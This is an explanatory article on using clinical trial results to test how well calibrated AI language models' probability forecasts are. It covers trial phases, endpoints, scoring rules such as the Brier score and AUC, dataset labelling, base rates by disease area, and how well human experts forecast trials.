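# Clinical trial outcomes as a test of AI forecasting calibration

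## Clinical trials, probability forecasts and the case for combining them

In a clinical trial, researchers give a treatment to people under a written plan to learn whether it is safe and effective. A probability forecast states how likely an event is, such as a 60% chance that a particular trial will succeed. Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, will produce such forecasts on request, about trials or almost anything else. Researchers can test directly how far to trust these forecasts by waiting for the outcomes and comparing the two.

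Checking calibration is slow for many questions about AI itself, such as when a system will be able to do some kind of work, and these questions have few precedents. *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023) lists further difficulties. Clinical trials look like a convenient substitute. Thousands already have results, new results come out all the time, and investigators define success in advance for each trial.

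### How a trial reaches its answer

A new drug normally goes through three phases of trials before a company can sell it. FDA's *Step 3*, a public guide from the US Food and Drug Administration, which approves drugs for the American market, gives the typical size and length of each phase. Phase 1 enrolls 20 to 100 people, often healthy volunteers, and lasts several months. It tests how much of the drug people can tolerate and identifies its immediate side effects. Phase 2 enrolls up to several hundred patients, lasts up to two years, and looks for side effects and early signs of benefit. Phase 3 enrolls 300 to 3,000 patients, lasts one to four years, and tests whether the drug helps. About 70% of drugs in phase 1 move on to phase 2, and about 33% of those in phase 2 move on to phase 3.

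Patients get better or worse for many reasons besides the drug, so a phase 3 trial usually compares groups of patients, called arms. The treatment arm receives the drug, while the control arm receives a placebo or the usual treatment. In a randomised trial, patients are assigned to arms at random, so the arms differ at the start only by chance, even in respects nobody thought to measure. If the patients in one arm then do better, the two main explanations are the drug and chance.

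Before the trial starts, the researchers name its primary endpoint, the measurement by which they will judge it. An endpoint is easy to confuse with a finding. *CT Open* (Wang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), which describes a public contest in trial prediction, gives an example in which the endpoint is the survival rate at five years and the result is that 85% of patients were alive at that point. Fixing the endpoint early makes it harder for a sponsor (the company or institution responsible for the trial) to measure twenty things and announce only the one that came out well.

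Meeting the endpoint usually means reaching statistical significance. Statisticians calculate how often a difference at least as large as the observed one, in either direction, would occur if the drug did nothing. By the usual convention, the result is significant if that probability is below 5%. Half of these chance differences favour the control arm, so a useless drug meets its endpoint about one time in forty.

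The opposite error is much more common. Power is the chance that a trial reaches significance if the drug has the effect the trial's designers assumed, and it depends heavily on the number of patients. Suppose 30% of patients recover on placebo and 45% on the drug. With 100 patients in each arm, the power is about 60%; with 200, it is nearly 90%. Even a forecaster who knew the drug's true effect should give the smaller trial only about a 60% chance of reaching significance.

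Trials of that size or smaller are common. *Design, power, and alpha levels in randomized phase II oncology trials* (2022) covers 186 randomised phase 2 cancer trials with a median of 100 participants in total. Of these, 62 met their endpoint, 119 did not, and 5 were equivocal. Some of the 119 probably tested effective drugs on too few people, but the result alone does not show which ones. Stewart and Kurzrock (2013), in *Fool’s gold, lost treasures, and the randomized clinical trial*, add that a cancer drug may work only against tumours with one mutation. Researchers may then discard it because the benefit is not statistically significant across all patients, while a similar drug may pass a large and expensive trial because of a benefit in the same kind of subgroup. A forecast about an endpoint is therefore a forecast about both the drug and the trial design.

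The plan goes into a registry, mainly the US government's ClinicalTrials.gov, which gives every trial an identifier beginning with NCT and keeps each posted version of its record. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (Fezzi, 2026), an audit of language models' forecasts about cancer trials, uses this history to recover what a record contained before there was any outcome to report.

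The readout is the first public announcement of a trial's results. It may be a press release, a conference talk or a line in a company's financial filing, and the official registry entry can follow years later. If the results are good, the sponsor applies to the FDA for approval, and the agency's reviewers weigh the evidence on safety and effectiveness. Meeting the endpoint does not guarantee approval. The FDA's default used to be two adequate and well-controlled trials. In February 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*, by two senior FDA officials, Prasad and Makary (2026), announced that one trial would normally be enough if other evidence supported it, such as evidence from animal models or from other drugs of the same class. In *Experts react to FDA’s shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs* (Al-Faruque, 2026), former officials objected to how the agency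 had developed and announced the policy. The FDA released a revised draft guidance, *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products*, in June. Past approval rates therefore reflect a standard that is being replaced, which is one reason to ask forecasters whether a trial will meet its endpoint rather than whether the drug will be approved.

### Scoring a probability

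A single trial result cannot show whether a 70% forecast of success was a good one, because one outcome can only prove a forecast wrong if it was 0% or 100%. If the trial fails, the forecast may still have been good, since three in ten trials given that chance should fail. If it succeeds, 70% looks better than 50% and worse than 99%, but the success doesn't show which of these numbers was sensible. *Prognosticating for Adult Patients With Advanced Incurable Cancer* describes the same problem for doctors whose patient has a 40% chance of surviving two weeks, and compares them to weather forecasters who give a chance of rain.

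Judging a forecaster therefore takes many forecasts, and counting the correct ones is not enough. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* points out that getting 85% of questions right means nothing unless we know how hard they were.

Suppose ten trials report results and four meet their primary endpoint. Forecaster A knows only that about 40% of such trials succeed, and gives each a 40% chance of success. Forecaster B has studied the trials and gives each its own probability. All the figures in this example are invented.

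| Trial | Met endpoint? | A's forecast | A's squared error | B's forecast | B's squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 40% | 0.36 | 99% | 0.00 |
| 2 | Yes | 40% | 0.36 | 95% | 0.00 |
| 3 | Yes | 40% | 0.36 | 90% | 0.01 |
| 4 | No | 40% | 0.16 | 85% | 0.72 |
| 5 | Yes | 40% | 0.36 | 80% | 0.04 |
| 6 | No | 40% | 0.16 | 75% | 0.56 |
| 7 | No | 40% | 0.16 | 75% | 0.56 |
| 8 | No | 40% | 0.16 | 70% | 0.49 |
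| 9 | No | 40% | 0.16 | 60% | 0.36 |
| 10 | No | 40% | 0.16 | 10% | 0.01 |
| **Average** | 40% | 40% | **0.24** | 74% | **0.28** |

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A is perfectly calibrated on these ten trials because A gave each one a 40% chance and four succeeded. B is badly calibrated because B gave nine trials a chance of 60% or more, 81% on average, and only four of the nine succeeded.

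Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to the events that happen than to those that do not. The usual measure is the AUC ("area under the curve"), which is the share of success-failure pairs in which the success had the higher forecast, with ties counting as half. The four successes and six failures make 24 pairs. B gave the success the higher forecast in 23 of them, all except trial 5 against trial 4, so B's AUC is 0.96. A's forecasts tie in every pair, so A has no discrimination and its AUC is 0.5, the same as guessing. The AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so halving all of B's would not change it.

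The Brier score measures both qualities together. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, with success counted as 1 and failure as 0, so lower is better. On trial 4, B forecast 0.85 and the outcome was 0, so the squared error is 0.72. Across all the trials, B scores 0.28 and A scores 0.24, while a forecast of 50% every time would score 0.25. B plainly knows more about these trials than A does but has the worst of the three scores, mostly because B gave four trials that failed a 70% or higher chance of success.

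B's forecasts are easier to correct than A's because B's ranking of the trials contains useful information and A's does not. Someone who knew B's habits could treat every forecast of 80% or more as 80% and every lower forecast as 0%. On these ten trials, that adjustment gives a Brier score of 0.08, though this is too optimistic because whoever makes the adjustment has already seen the outcomes.

A's respectable score also depends on the mix of trials. If a share *p* of them succeed, a forecaster who always states *p* has a Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*). That is 0.25 when half succeed, 0.19 when three quarters do and 0.09 when nine tenths do. A Brier score of 0.15 would therefore be good if half the trials succeeded, but worse than that constant forecast if nine tenths did.

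Some real forecasters resemble B. Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, asked the scientists leading newly registered trials for the probability that their own trial would succeed. On the 104 trials with known primary outcomes, the investigators' AUC was 0.76 and their Brier score was 0.25, no better than forecasting 50% every time. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), a benchmark of forecasts on real-world events, likewise reports that language models rank differently depending on the measure.

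Ten trials are far too few for any of this to be reliable. Even if each had a true 40% chance of success, exactly four would succeed only about one time in four, and A would look miscalibrated the rest of the time. Fifty is still a small sample. *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Human Superforecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a noisy forecaster beats a perfect one 24% of the time in a tournament of 50 questions.

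### The case for trials

The argument for testing AI forecasters on clinical trials contains three claims: that trials produce many outcomes quickly, that past frequencies provide a strong baseline, and that skill at forecasting trials carries over to questions such as AI progress. Different people make these claims, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), of the forecasting company FutureSearch, write that developing and evaluating AI forecasters requires "large numbers of diverse and difficult questions", and they built a system that generated 1,499. Clinical trials can also supply many questions. Wang and colleagues plan four contests a year, and their first two test sets contain 314 and 240 trials. Fezzi recommends trial registries because "Outcomes are objective and dated", which concerns clarity more than speed. A single trial is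 slow, and AI may not change that much. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* notes that someone must still recruit the patients and follow them over time. But forecasters can still get results quickly, because at any moment some trials that began years ago are about to report.

Benjamin and colleagues write that predictions from base rates (the share of comparable past cases in which the event happened) "often provide reasonably accurate, if crude, forecasts". They used one as a baseline for judging experts, reasoning that decision-makers should be sceptical of an expert who does significantly worse than such a simple rule. A 2020 US National Science Foundation award, whose abstract Grantome reproduces, used cancer trials to test the same idea, under the name "outside view", which means comparing a problem with similar past cases before considering its peculiarities.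 According to the abstract, choosing those cases is difficult. A phase 3 trial of a new lung cancer drug is a phase 3 trial, a cancer trial and a trial by a particular sponsor, and the past success rate may differ for each, so the strength of the baseline depends on which group is chosen.

Researchers can study trial prediction without claiming that the skill carries over to forecasting AI progress. Wang and colleagues hope to advance research on "forecasting real-world outcomes before they occur", and the Science Foundation abstract expresses hope for better predictions of trials and "similarly complex activities", but neither mentions AI progress. The more general claim comes from people who test forecasters on many subjects. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* calls forecasting "a valuable proxy for general intelligence" because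 it combines data gathering, causal reasoning and probabilistic thinking. Bosse and colleagues call it "a robust measure of general intelligence". Applying this claim to trials and AI progress requires the further assumption that one narrow subject can stand in for forecasting in general. A more modest version would make trials one subject among many, in the hope that a model with good calibration on all of them would be well calibrated in general.

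Tim Hua thinks forecasting is a reasonable benchmark for overconfidence in AI systems, but worries that skill at it will not generalise to "being well calibrated about your own work" (*Tim Hua's Shortform*, a page of notes on the forum LessWrong).

There is also some tension between the claims. *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, by the forecasting firm Good Judgment, argues that AI has structural advantages on questions with "abundant historical data, clear base rates, and short feedback loops". Its examples are interest rates, stock prices and temperatures, not trials. But a long record and usable base rates are much of the reason to use trials. If those features also make a question easy for an AI system, then a good score on trials is weakest as evidence about questions that lack them, which include most questions about AI progress.

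## What is being predicted, and how soon the answer arrives

Predicting a "trial outcome" can mean predicting any of several events: whether the trial will run to its planned end, whether it will meet its primary endpoint, whether one arm will do significantly better than another on a particular measure, whether the drug will move on to the next phase, or whether a regulator will approve it. The same trial can succeed on some of these and fail on others.

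### One trial, five answers

EMERGE was a phase 3 trial of aducanumab, an antibody for Alzheimer's disease that Biogen developed with Eisai. It began in 2015 alongside ENGAGE, a second trial of the same design. Each compared a low and a high dose with placebo, and the primary endpoint was the change in a dementia rating after 78 weeks.

In March 2019, Biogen and Eisai (2019) announced that they were stopping both trials. An independent committee had carried out a futility analysis, which estimates partway through a trial how likely it is to succeed if it continues, and found that neither trial was likely to meet its primary endpoint. The calculation assumed that the drug worked about equally well in both trials, and in patients who enrolled early and late. These assumptions did not hold. When Biogen analysed all the data collected up to the announcement, patients on the high dose had declined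 significantly more slowly than those on placebo in EMERGE, but not in ENGAGE. By December, Biogen was planning to apply for approval, as Hoffman (2019) reported in *New Analyses Suggest High-Dose Aducanumab Reduces Clinical Decline in Early Alzheimer Disease*.

The FDA granted aducanumab accelerated approval in June 2021. It accepted the removal of amyloid plaques from the brain as a likely sign of benefit and required another trial to confirm that benefit. Biogen enrolled 1,027 patients in *A Study to Verify the Clinical Benefit of Aducanumab*, also a phase 3 trial, and then terminated it.

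| Possible "outcome" | Answer for EMERGE |
|---|---|
| Ran to completion | No |
| Met its primary endpoint | Yes, at the high dose, seven months after the companies said this was unlikely |
| Treatment better than placebo on the dementia rating | High dose yes, low dose no |
| Drug moved to the next phase | Unclear: no further phase comes before approval, but another phase 3 trial followed |
| Drug approved | Yes, on evidence other than the primary endpoint |

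A forecaster who gave EMERGE a 90% chance of "success" could therefore score very well or very badly. Even if the question had specified the primary endpoint, almost anyone resolving it in April 2019 would have wrongly answered no. ENGAGE missed its endpoint, but a dataset that labels trials by whether the drug reached the market would record it as a success.

### How researchers label past trials

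Reconstructing this much history for every trial would take too long, so researchers who build large datasets use simpler rules. In *HINT*, Fu, Huang and colleagues (2022) released Trial Outcome Prediction (TOP), a collection of 17,538 trials, and defined success as meeting the primary endpoint. A team at IQVIA, a company that runs trials for drug makers, labeled the trials by hand and classed 57.0% as successes. TOP covers only small-molecule drugs, so it excludes antibodies such as aducanumab.

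An earlier version of the same paper, by Fu, Huang and colleagues (2021), instead took the p-value, the probability used to judge statistical significance, from each trial's registry entry. A trial counted as a success if its p-value was below 0.05. This rule needs no experts, but a p-value alone does not show which arm did better, and a trial may have several p-values. The rule also works only where the sponsor has posted a statistical analysis, and this version of TOP kept only trials with an associated journal publication. Of its 7,062 trials, 48.8% counted as successes.

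The two versions differ much more in their phase 3 test sets, where successes make up 40% of the 2021 set and 75% of the 2022 set. Some of this gap is deliberate. In 2021, Fu and colleagues designed the test sets around the FDA's figures for how many drugs move on from each phase, using 30% for phase 3. That rate is not the same as the share of trials that meet their endpoints. A forecaster who gave every phase 3 trial a 75% chance of success would be perfectly calibrated on the 2022 set and 35 percentage points too optimistic on the 2021 set.

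The word "approval" can mislead as well. *TrialBench* (Chen, Hu and colleagues, 2024), a group of datasets for trial prediction, uses it to mean that a drug passed a particular phase, so a drug can gain "approval" in phase 1 years before any regulator considers allowing its sale. These labels come from TrialTrove, a commercial database. A separate *TrialBench* dataset on the reasons for failure leaves out trials that ended for business reasons, such as a change in company strategy, because these are hard to predict. That makes sense for a study of drugs and trial designs, but someone forecasting a live trial cannot rule out that the sponsor will cancel it for such reasons.

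Hand labelling also covers only a small part of the registry, which holds more than 400,000 trials. The Clinical Trial Outcome (CTO) benchmark covers about 125,000 by inferring labels from indirect evidence. A language model interprets the abstracts of published papers. Other programs check whether a later-phase trial followed, whether news coverage was favourable and how the sponsor's share price moved, and they collect details such as p-values and patient dropout. Because none of these signals is reliable alone, a statistical procedure called weak supervision combines them into one label, giving more weight to those that seem more accurate.

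CTO's labels agree with human labels at an F1 score of 0.91 across all phases and 0.94 in phase 3. F1 combines the share of trials labelled successes that really succeeded with the share of real successes that were labelled correctly. It doesn't count correctly labelled failures, so it makes any method look better when successes are common. On a set where 75% of trials succeed, as in TOP's newer phase 3 test set, labelling every trial a success would already give an F1 of 0.86. With the same success rate, and equal numbers of false successes and false failures, an F1 of 0.94 would mean that about 9% of all labels were wrong and that 18% of failures were labelled successes. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would look too pessimistic about some of those mislabelled failures, because they would be scored as successes.

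A less obvious problem with combining the signals is that they concern different events. A later trial is evidence that the drug's development continued, a p-value is evidence about an endpoint, and a share price reflects what investors had expected. Biogen's shares lost more than a quarter of their value on the day it stopped EMERGE and gained about as much on the day it announced the reversal. A combined label may be right most of the time without corresponding to any one question a forecaster could answer.

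In their contest, CT Open, Wang and colleagues instead tie each question to one measure and, where relevant, to particular arms of the trial. Their three classes are:

- **Superiority:** whether the treatment arm did significantly better than the comparison arm. About 78% of the questions are of this kind.
- **Comparative effect:** whether the treatment arm did significantly better, significantly worse, or neither.
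- **Endpoint:** whether the trial met an endpoint or, in a second version, whether at least one arm did.

The two versions of the endpoint question matter for a trial like EMERGE, where only one dose worked. A language model derives the answers from the published results, and a physician-scientist who checked 100 of them judged 99 accurate. Several questions may be about the same trial. One test set has 605 questions on 314 trials, and the other has 857 on 240, or about 3.6 per trial. If a drug does nothing, most questions about its trial will probably have the same answer, so 857 questions are much weaker evidence about calibration than 857 separate trials would be.

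### Why trials stop early

Whether a trial finishes is the easiest outcome to read from the registry, and it is the one that Fezzi asked language models to predict for phase 3 cancer trials. It has little to do with whether the drug works. Fezzi used keywords to sort the reasons that sponsors gave for stopping 434 trials:

| Reason for stopping | Trials | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy or futility | 68 | 15.7% |
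| Safety or toxicity | 36 | 8.3% |
| Too few patients enrolling | 122 | 28.1% |
| Administration, business or funding | 72 | 16.6% |
| Other or unclear | 93 | 21.4% |
| None recorded | 43 | 9.9% |

Nearly half of the trials stopped because of enrolment, administration or money. Predicting these stops mostly requires judging whether hospitals will find enough patients and whether the sponsor will keep paying. Leaving out the unclear and missing reasons would raise the efficacy share to only 23%. The 68 may not all be failures, since a keyword search for "efficacy" could also catch a trial stopped early because the drug was clearly working.

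Completion doesn't imply success either. A trial that runs to its planned end and finds no benefit still counts as completed, while EMERGE would count as stopped for futility.

Fezzi also tried narrower definitions on the trials that started after 2015. Of these 675 trials, 75.4% ran to completion. Excluding trials that stopped because of enrolment, administration or sponsor decisions raises the completion rate to 88.1%. Counting only the trials that stopped for efficacy or futility alongside the completed ones raises it to 94.1%. The best constant forecast therefore rises by almost 19 percentage points solely because fewer stopped trials are counted.

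### How long the answer takes

Trials are slow when measured from registration. According to Chen and colleagues, it typically takes 7 to 11 years to bring a drug through all three phases. Phase 3 typically takes one to four years, but a single trial can take longer. About 11% of the trials in Wang and colleagues' two test sets had started before 2020, and none had public results until 2025.

Reporting adds to the delay. In Fezzi's cancer trials, sponsors posted results on the registry a median of 12 months after completion, which is also the deadline US law sets for many trials. The true delay is probably longer, because this figure leaves out sponsors who had posted nothing.

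The registry's status field can change even later, so it is a poor guide to when the answer became known. Fezzi found 136 cancer trials whose status first changed to completed or terminated after 1 December 2025. In 27 of them, researchers had finished collecting data on the primary endpoint before 2024. Those entries were not necessarily wrong, because a trial can properly stay open after that point while researchers follow the patients for other purposes. In a separate group of 65 trials whose status became final after the same date, 46 had posted results beforehand.

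A press release can arrive much sooner than either. EMERGE's sponsors told the public about the futility analysis in March 2019, less than four years after the trial began and long before any complete results. Wang and colleagues note that the first announcement can be hard to find because it may appear in an obscure article.

The question writer can choose the time from question to answer. Wang and colleagues use windows of three months. Short windows are a large practical advantage for testing AI systems, since a test that began when a trial was registered might outlast several generations of models. But asking closer to the result also changes what the forecaster has to predict.

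Suppose that 100 trials start on the same day and that each should report after three years. Twenty stop within the first two years and count as failures. The other 80 finish, and 48 of them meet their endpoint. These figures are invented, but they show how much the timing matters:

| When someone asks or scores | Trials included | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| At the start, scoring all trials at the end | 100 | 48% |
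| After two years, scoring only the known outcomes | 20 | 0% |
| Just before the remaining trials report | 80 | 60% |

A forecaster who gave every trial a 48% chance of success at the start would be perfectly calibrated, but would look far too optimistic to anyone who checked after two years. Just before the readout, the forecast should be 60%, and the task is easier because the trials most likely to run into trouble have already dropped out.

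TOP has something like the two-year problem. Fu and colleagues report that the success rate falls among trials that started after 2015, because most of those that had already finished had stopped early or failed. The fall seems to be concentrated in the most recent trials, since by their counts 60% of the labelled trials that started between 2015 and 2021 succeeded, compared with 61% of those from the previous five years.

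### Which results reach the public

Trial results are announced often. BioWorld, a trade news service, tracked 262 readouts across the three phases in May 2026 (Lanier, 2026, *Phase III wins in May span gene therapy, gout, and pancreatic cancer*). The monthly totals from January to April were 144, 152, 209 and 143, which brings the five-month total to 910.

Far fewer of these would settle a forecasting question. Only 83 of the May readouts came from phase 3. Of those, 17 were positive, one trial failed to meet its primary endpoints, and the other 65 were in neither group. The success rate is 94% if the 65 are excluded and 20% if they are included, but neither figure is a sensible base rate. Some of the 65 may have been updates on trials whose main results were already public, so a forecaster could have looked those results up. Companies often present such updates, which include longer follow-up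 and subgroup results, at medical conferences.

April was similar. *Daraxonrasib, emactuzumab headline April's phase III cancer wins* (Lanier, 2026) lists 37 phase 3 readouts, of which 15 were positive and two were failures. Together, the two months had 32 positive results and three failures. At that pace, a year would bring about 210 clear phase 3 results, only 18 of them failures. That might be enough to check a forecaster's high probabilities, but it would provide very little evidence about the low ones.

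The true success rate of phase 3 trials is probably below 91%, since the rate in TOP's newer test set is 75%. Failures may reach the public later than successes, or in a form that is harder to recognise. A publicly traded company usually has to tell investors about an important failure, but it can put a favourable secondary measure in the headline. Universities and private companies are under less pressure to announce results quickly.

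The effect on calibration depends on how the tester treats trials whose results are not announced. Suppose 100 trials have finished, half of them successfully, and the sponsors announce 45 of the 50 successes and 25 of the 50 failures. If the tester drops the unannounced trials, the observed success rate is 45 out of 70, or 64%, and a forecaster who correctly gave every trial a 50% chance of success looks too pessimistic. If the question was whether the sponsor would announce a success by a certain date, each unannounced trial counts as a no. The observed rate is then 45%, and the same forecaster looks slightly too optimistic.

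Missing results are a more lasting problem than late ones. A quarterly contest can score a delayed failure in a later round, but it can never score a failure that nobody reports. Datasets built from posted results also omit unreported failures. Fezzi's search allowed for withdrawn trials, which end before enrolling anyone, but all 434 stopped trials in the sample had been terminated after enrolment began, presumably because a trial without patients has no results to post.

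Registration partly solves this problem. Before any results are out, a tester can list the trials that are due to report, then look for a result from each one and publish how many had none. In the example above, readers would then know that 30 of the 100 trials had no reported result, and that the true success rate could be anywhere from 45% to 75%.

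## The baselines: past success rates, human experts and the limit set by chance

The two obvious baselines for an AI system that forecasts clinical trials are past success rates and human experts' forecasts. The best score any forecaster can expect is that of someone who knew everything about each drug except how chance would affect its trial.

### Past success rates

Most published success rates describe drug programmes, not trials. A programme is the development of one drug for one disease. It succeeds in a phase if the company moves the drug on to the next phase or, after phase 3, wins approval. The most widely cited figures come from a series that began with a journal article in 2014 and continued in reports by the data company Citeline and BIO, the American biotechnology trade association. The 2014 article estimated that a programme entering phase 1 had a 10.4% chance of ending in approval.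 *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) updates this to 6.7%, using 10,954 programmes. *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters* (Wong, Siah and Lo, 2018) used a different method on records of more than 21,000 compounds and got 13.8%.

| Estimate | Years | Phase 1 to 2 | Phase 2 to 3 | Phase 3 to approval | Phase 1 to approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
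| 2014 article | 2003–2011 | 64.5% | 32.4% | 50.0% | 10.4% |
| 2016 report | 2006–2015 | 63.2% | 30.7% | 49.6% | 9.6% |
| Chancellor | 2014–2023 | 47.3% | 28.0% | 50.5% | 6.7% |
| Wong and colleagues | 2000–2015 | 66.4% | 58.3% | 59.0% | 13.8% |

Most of the fall from 10.4% to 6.7% happened in phase 1. According to Chancellor, this is because companies increasingly enrol patients in phase 1 and look for early signs that the drug works, so they abandon weak drugs sooner. The phase 3 rate stayed close to 50% throughout, although Chancellor notes a dip in 2021–2023. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute’s Global R&D Trends 2026 Report Finds Credible Signal*, reports that industry-wide success rates did not change in 2025. A small group of programmes that used AI, mostly to design molecules, had a 75% success rate in phase 1 but did no better than comparable programmes in phase 2.

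Wong and colleagues' success rate differs from the others largely because of how they handle missing trials. If a database shows that a drug went through phases 1 and 3 but has no record of phase 2, they assume that phase 2 took place and succeeded. The other studies count only recorded transitions. When Wong and colleagues tried that method on their own data, their overall rate fell from 13.8% to 6.9%. The choice of method therefore affects the rate more than all the changes in the industry between the 2014 article and Chancellor's update. Wong and colleagues' assumption can also be wrong. Aducanumab, the Alzheimer's drug in the EMERGE trial, skipped phase 2, but their method would count it as having succeeded in that phase.

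Wong and colleagues treat an unfinished programme as terminated if it has made no visible progress for 360 days after phase 1, 540 days after phase 2 or 900 days after phase 3. Their three phase success rates multiply to 23%, but their overall success rate is 13.8%, because a programme still in phase 3 counts as a success in phases 1 and 2 but is left out of the overall calculation. Leaving out these programmes lowers the overall rate because they have survived so far.

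Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, counted drugs instead of programmes. If a company tests a drug against five diseases and wins approval for one, that counts as one success out of one by drug but one out of five by programme. The 18 large companies in their study tested 2,092 drugs between 2006 and 2022 and won 274 approvals, a success rate of 13.1%. The companies' individual rates averaged 14.3% and ranged from 8% at AbbVie to 23% at Amgen. Drugs that entered trials shortly before 2022 lower a company's rate, even though they had no time to reach approval.

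Success rates differ again when counted by trial. Companies completed 254 trials in non-small cell lung cancer in 2025, and 90 of them (35%) met their primary endpoint, according to *Annual Completed Clinical Trials Report* (Muscara and Noll, 2026). The true rate for completed trials is at least 35%, because the 254 include trials with unknown results. But the 254 exclude terminated trials, of which there were 1,002 across all diseases. A trial rate also doesn't translate directly into a programme rate, because programmes averaged 2.8 phase 3 trials each in Wong and colleagues' data.

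Despite these disagreements, nobody disputes that most drugs fail. *Need for NAMs*, a review of 25 publications on drugs that entered trials from 1963 onward, collected 60 estimates of the failure rate. *Six decades of evidence*, the reviewers' later reply to a critic, put the rate at about 80% to 91% over the whole period.

Success also varies greatly by disease:

| Disease area | Phase 3 to approval (Wong and colleagues) | Phase 1 to approval (Wong and colleagues) | Phase 1 to approval (Chancellor) |
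|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 35.5% | 3.4% | 4.7% |
| Nervous system | 51.1% | 15.0% | 5.3% (neurology only) |
| Cardiovascular | 62.2% | 25.5% | 6.0% |
| Autoimmune | 63.7% | 15.1% | 9.3% |
| Eye disease | 74.9% | 32.6% | 11.2% |
| Infectious disease | 75.3% | 25.2% | 8.4% |
| Vaccines | 85.4% | 33.4% | not separate |

Cancer's very low success rate is partly due to counting by programme. Wong and colleagues also calculated rates for lead indications only, meaning the main disease a company is developing each drug to treat. Cancer had 5.6 programmes for every lead programme, compared with 1.8 in other areas, so cancer companies seem to try each drug against many tumour types and succeed with few of them. Counting only lead programmes raises cancer's overall rate from 3.4% to 11.4%, while the rate for all other areas rises only from 20.9% to 23.4%.

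### Choosing a reference class

A reference class is the group of past cases from which a forecaster takes a base rate. Consider a large company that is about to report a phase 3 trial of a new lung cancer drug, which it gave only to patients whose tumours carry a particular mutation. All of these classes have some claim to include the trial:

| Reference class | Success rate | What counts as success |
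|---|---|---|
| All phase 3 programmes | 59% | Approval |
| Phase 3 cancer programmes | 36% | Approval |
| Phase 3 cancer programmes, lead indication | 49% | Approval |
| Phase 3 cancer programmes that select patients by a biological marker | 64% | Approval |
| GSK's phase 3 cancer trials, 1980–2010 | 42% | Significant benefit |
| A public Canadian group's phase 3 cancer trials, 1980–2010 | 25% | Significant benefit |
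| Company trials in non-small cell lung cancer completed in 2025, all phases | 35% | Primary endpoint met |
| TOP's newer phase 3 test set | 75% | Primary endpoint met |

The first four rates come from Wong and colleagues, and the two for 1980–2010 come from *Treatment Success in Cancer*, which compares trials by the drug company GSK with publicly sponsored ones.

The closest reference class for the trial is probably cancer programmes that select patients by a biological marker, such as a mutation. Their 64% success rate is almost double the 34% for cancer programmes that don't, but it is based on only 77 programmes, so chance alone could easily have moved it by five or six percentage points. A narrower class, such as lung cancer drugs for this one mutation, might contain only three or four past cases, too few to give a useful frequency. Small samples also weaken the comparison of sponsors.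 GSK ran 40 of those trials and the Canadian group 77, and the 99% confidence intervals for their success rates overlap. Even if the difference is real, it may mean that GSK chose trials that were more likely to succeed.

A poorly chosen base rate can make a forecaster's score much worse. A forecaster who always states *b* when the true success rate is *p* has an expected Brier score of *p*(1 − *p*) + (*b* − *p*)². Applying the 59% rate to cancer programmes, which succeed 35.5% of the time, therefore gives 0.28, which is worse than the 0.25 from saying 50% every time. The correct rate gives 0.23.

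Even a crude reference class carries a lot of information, though. On Wong and colleagues' phase 3 programmes, a forecaster who gave every programme a 59% chance of approval would get a Brier score of 0.242. One who gave each programme the approval rate for its disease area would get 0.220, with an AUC of 0.67, without knowing anything about the drug itself. These rates come from the same programmes they are scored on, but every area has more than 200 programmes, so the overlap makes little difference. A model tested on a mixture of diseases could therefore look skilful just because it had learned that vaccines usually succeed and cancer drugs usually fail. A fair test compares the model with rates by phase and disease area rather than with a single rate or 50%.

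### How well experts forecast trials

*Can Oncologists Predict the Efficacy of Treatments in Randomized Trials?* (Benjamin, Mandel and colleagues, 2021) reports how well 137 specialists in lung, colorectal and genitourinary cancer predicted whether ongoing trials would meet their primary endpoints. Each oncologist gave probabilities for five trials in their own specialty. Their average Brier score was 0.29, which is better than the 0.33 they would have got by picking a random number between 0% and 100% each time, but worse than the 0.25 they would have got by always saying 50%.

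A rule that used past success rates had a Brier score of 0.19. Since 40% of the trials succeeded, giving every trial the same probability would have scored at least 0.24, so the rule probably used different rates for different kinds of trial. The oncologists' AUC was 0.52, barely above chance. Averaging their forecasts for each trial improved their Brier score to 0.25, but this is not much evidence that they knew more as a group than individually. Averaging almost always helps a little, because the squared error of an average forecast can never be larger than the average of the individual squared errors. The averaged forecasts had an AUC of 0.43, slightly worse than guessing.

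Benjamin and colleagues, in their work on principal investigators, summarise a study in which 71 neurologists also showed little skill at predicting how patients in the treatment and placebo arms of three trials would fare. Like the oncologists' predictions, theirs tended to be extreme and overconfident.

The principal investigators were forecasting their own trials, which they should have known better than anyone. Benjamin and colleagues wrote to 4,443 of them within about six months of registration, and 740 replied. Besides the primary endpoint, the survey asked whether the trial would recruit as many patients as planned and whether it would close on schedule. The researchers then scored each forecast whose outcome they could establish:

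| Event | Trials | Average forecast | How often it happened | Brier score | Score using past rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Significant result on primary endpoint | 104 | 60% | 43% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Planned number of patients recruited | 281 | 79% | 43% | 0.38 | 0.26 |
| Closed on schedule | 536 | 72% | 13% | 0.52 | 0.14 |

The investigators did worst on the practical questions, where one might expect inside knowledge to help most. If they had all said 79% for recruitment, their score would have been about the same, so their knowledge of their own trials added almost nothing. If they had all said 72% for scheduling, they would have scored 0.46, better than their actual 0.52. They ranked trials fairly well only on the primary endpoint, where their optimism cancelled out the benefit.

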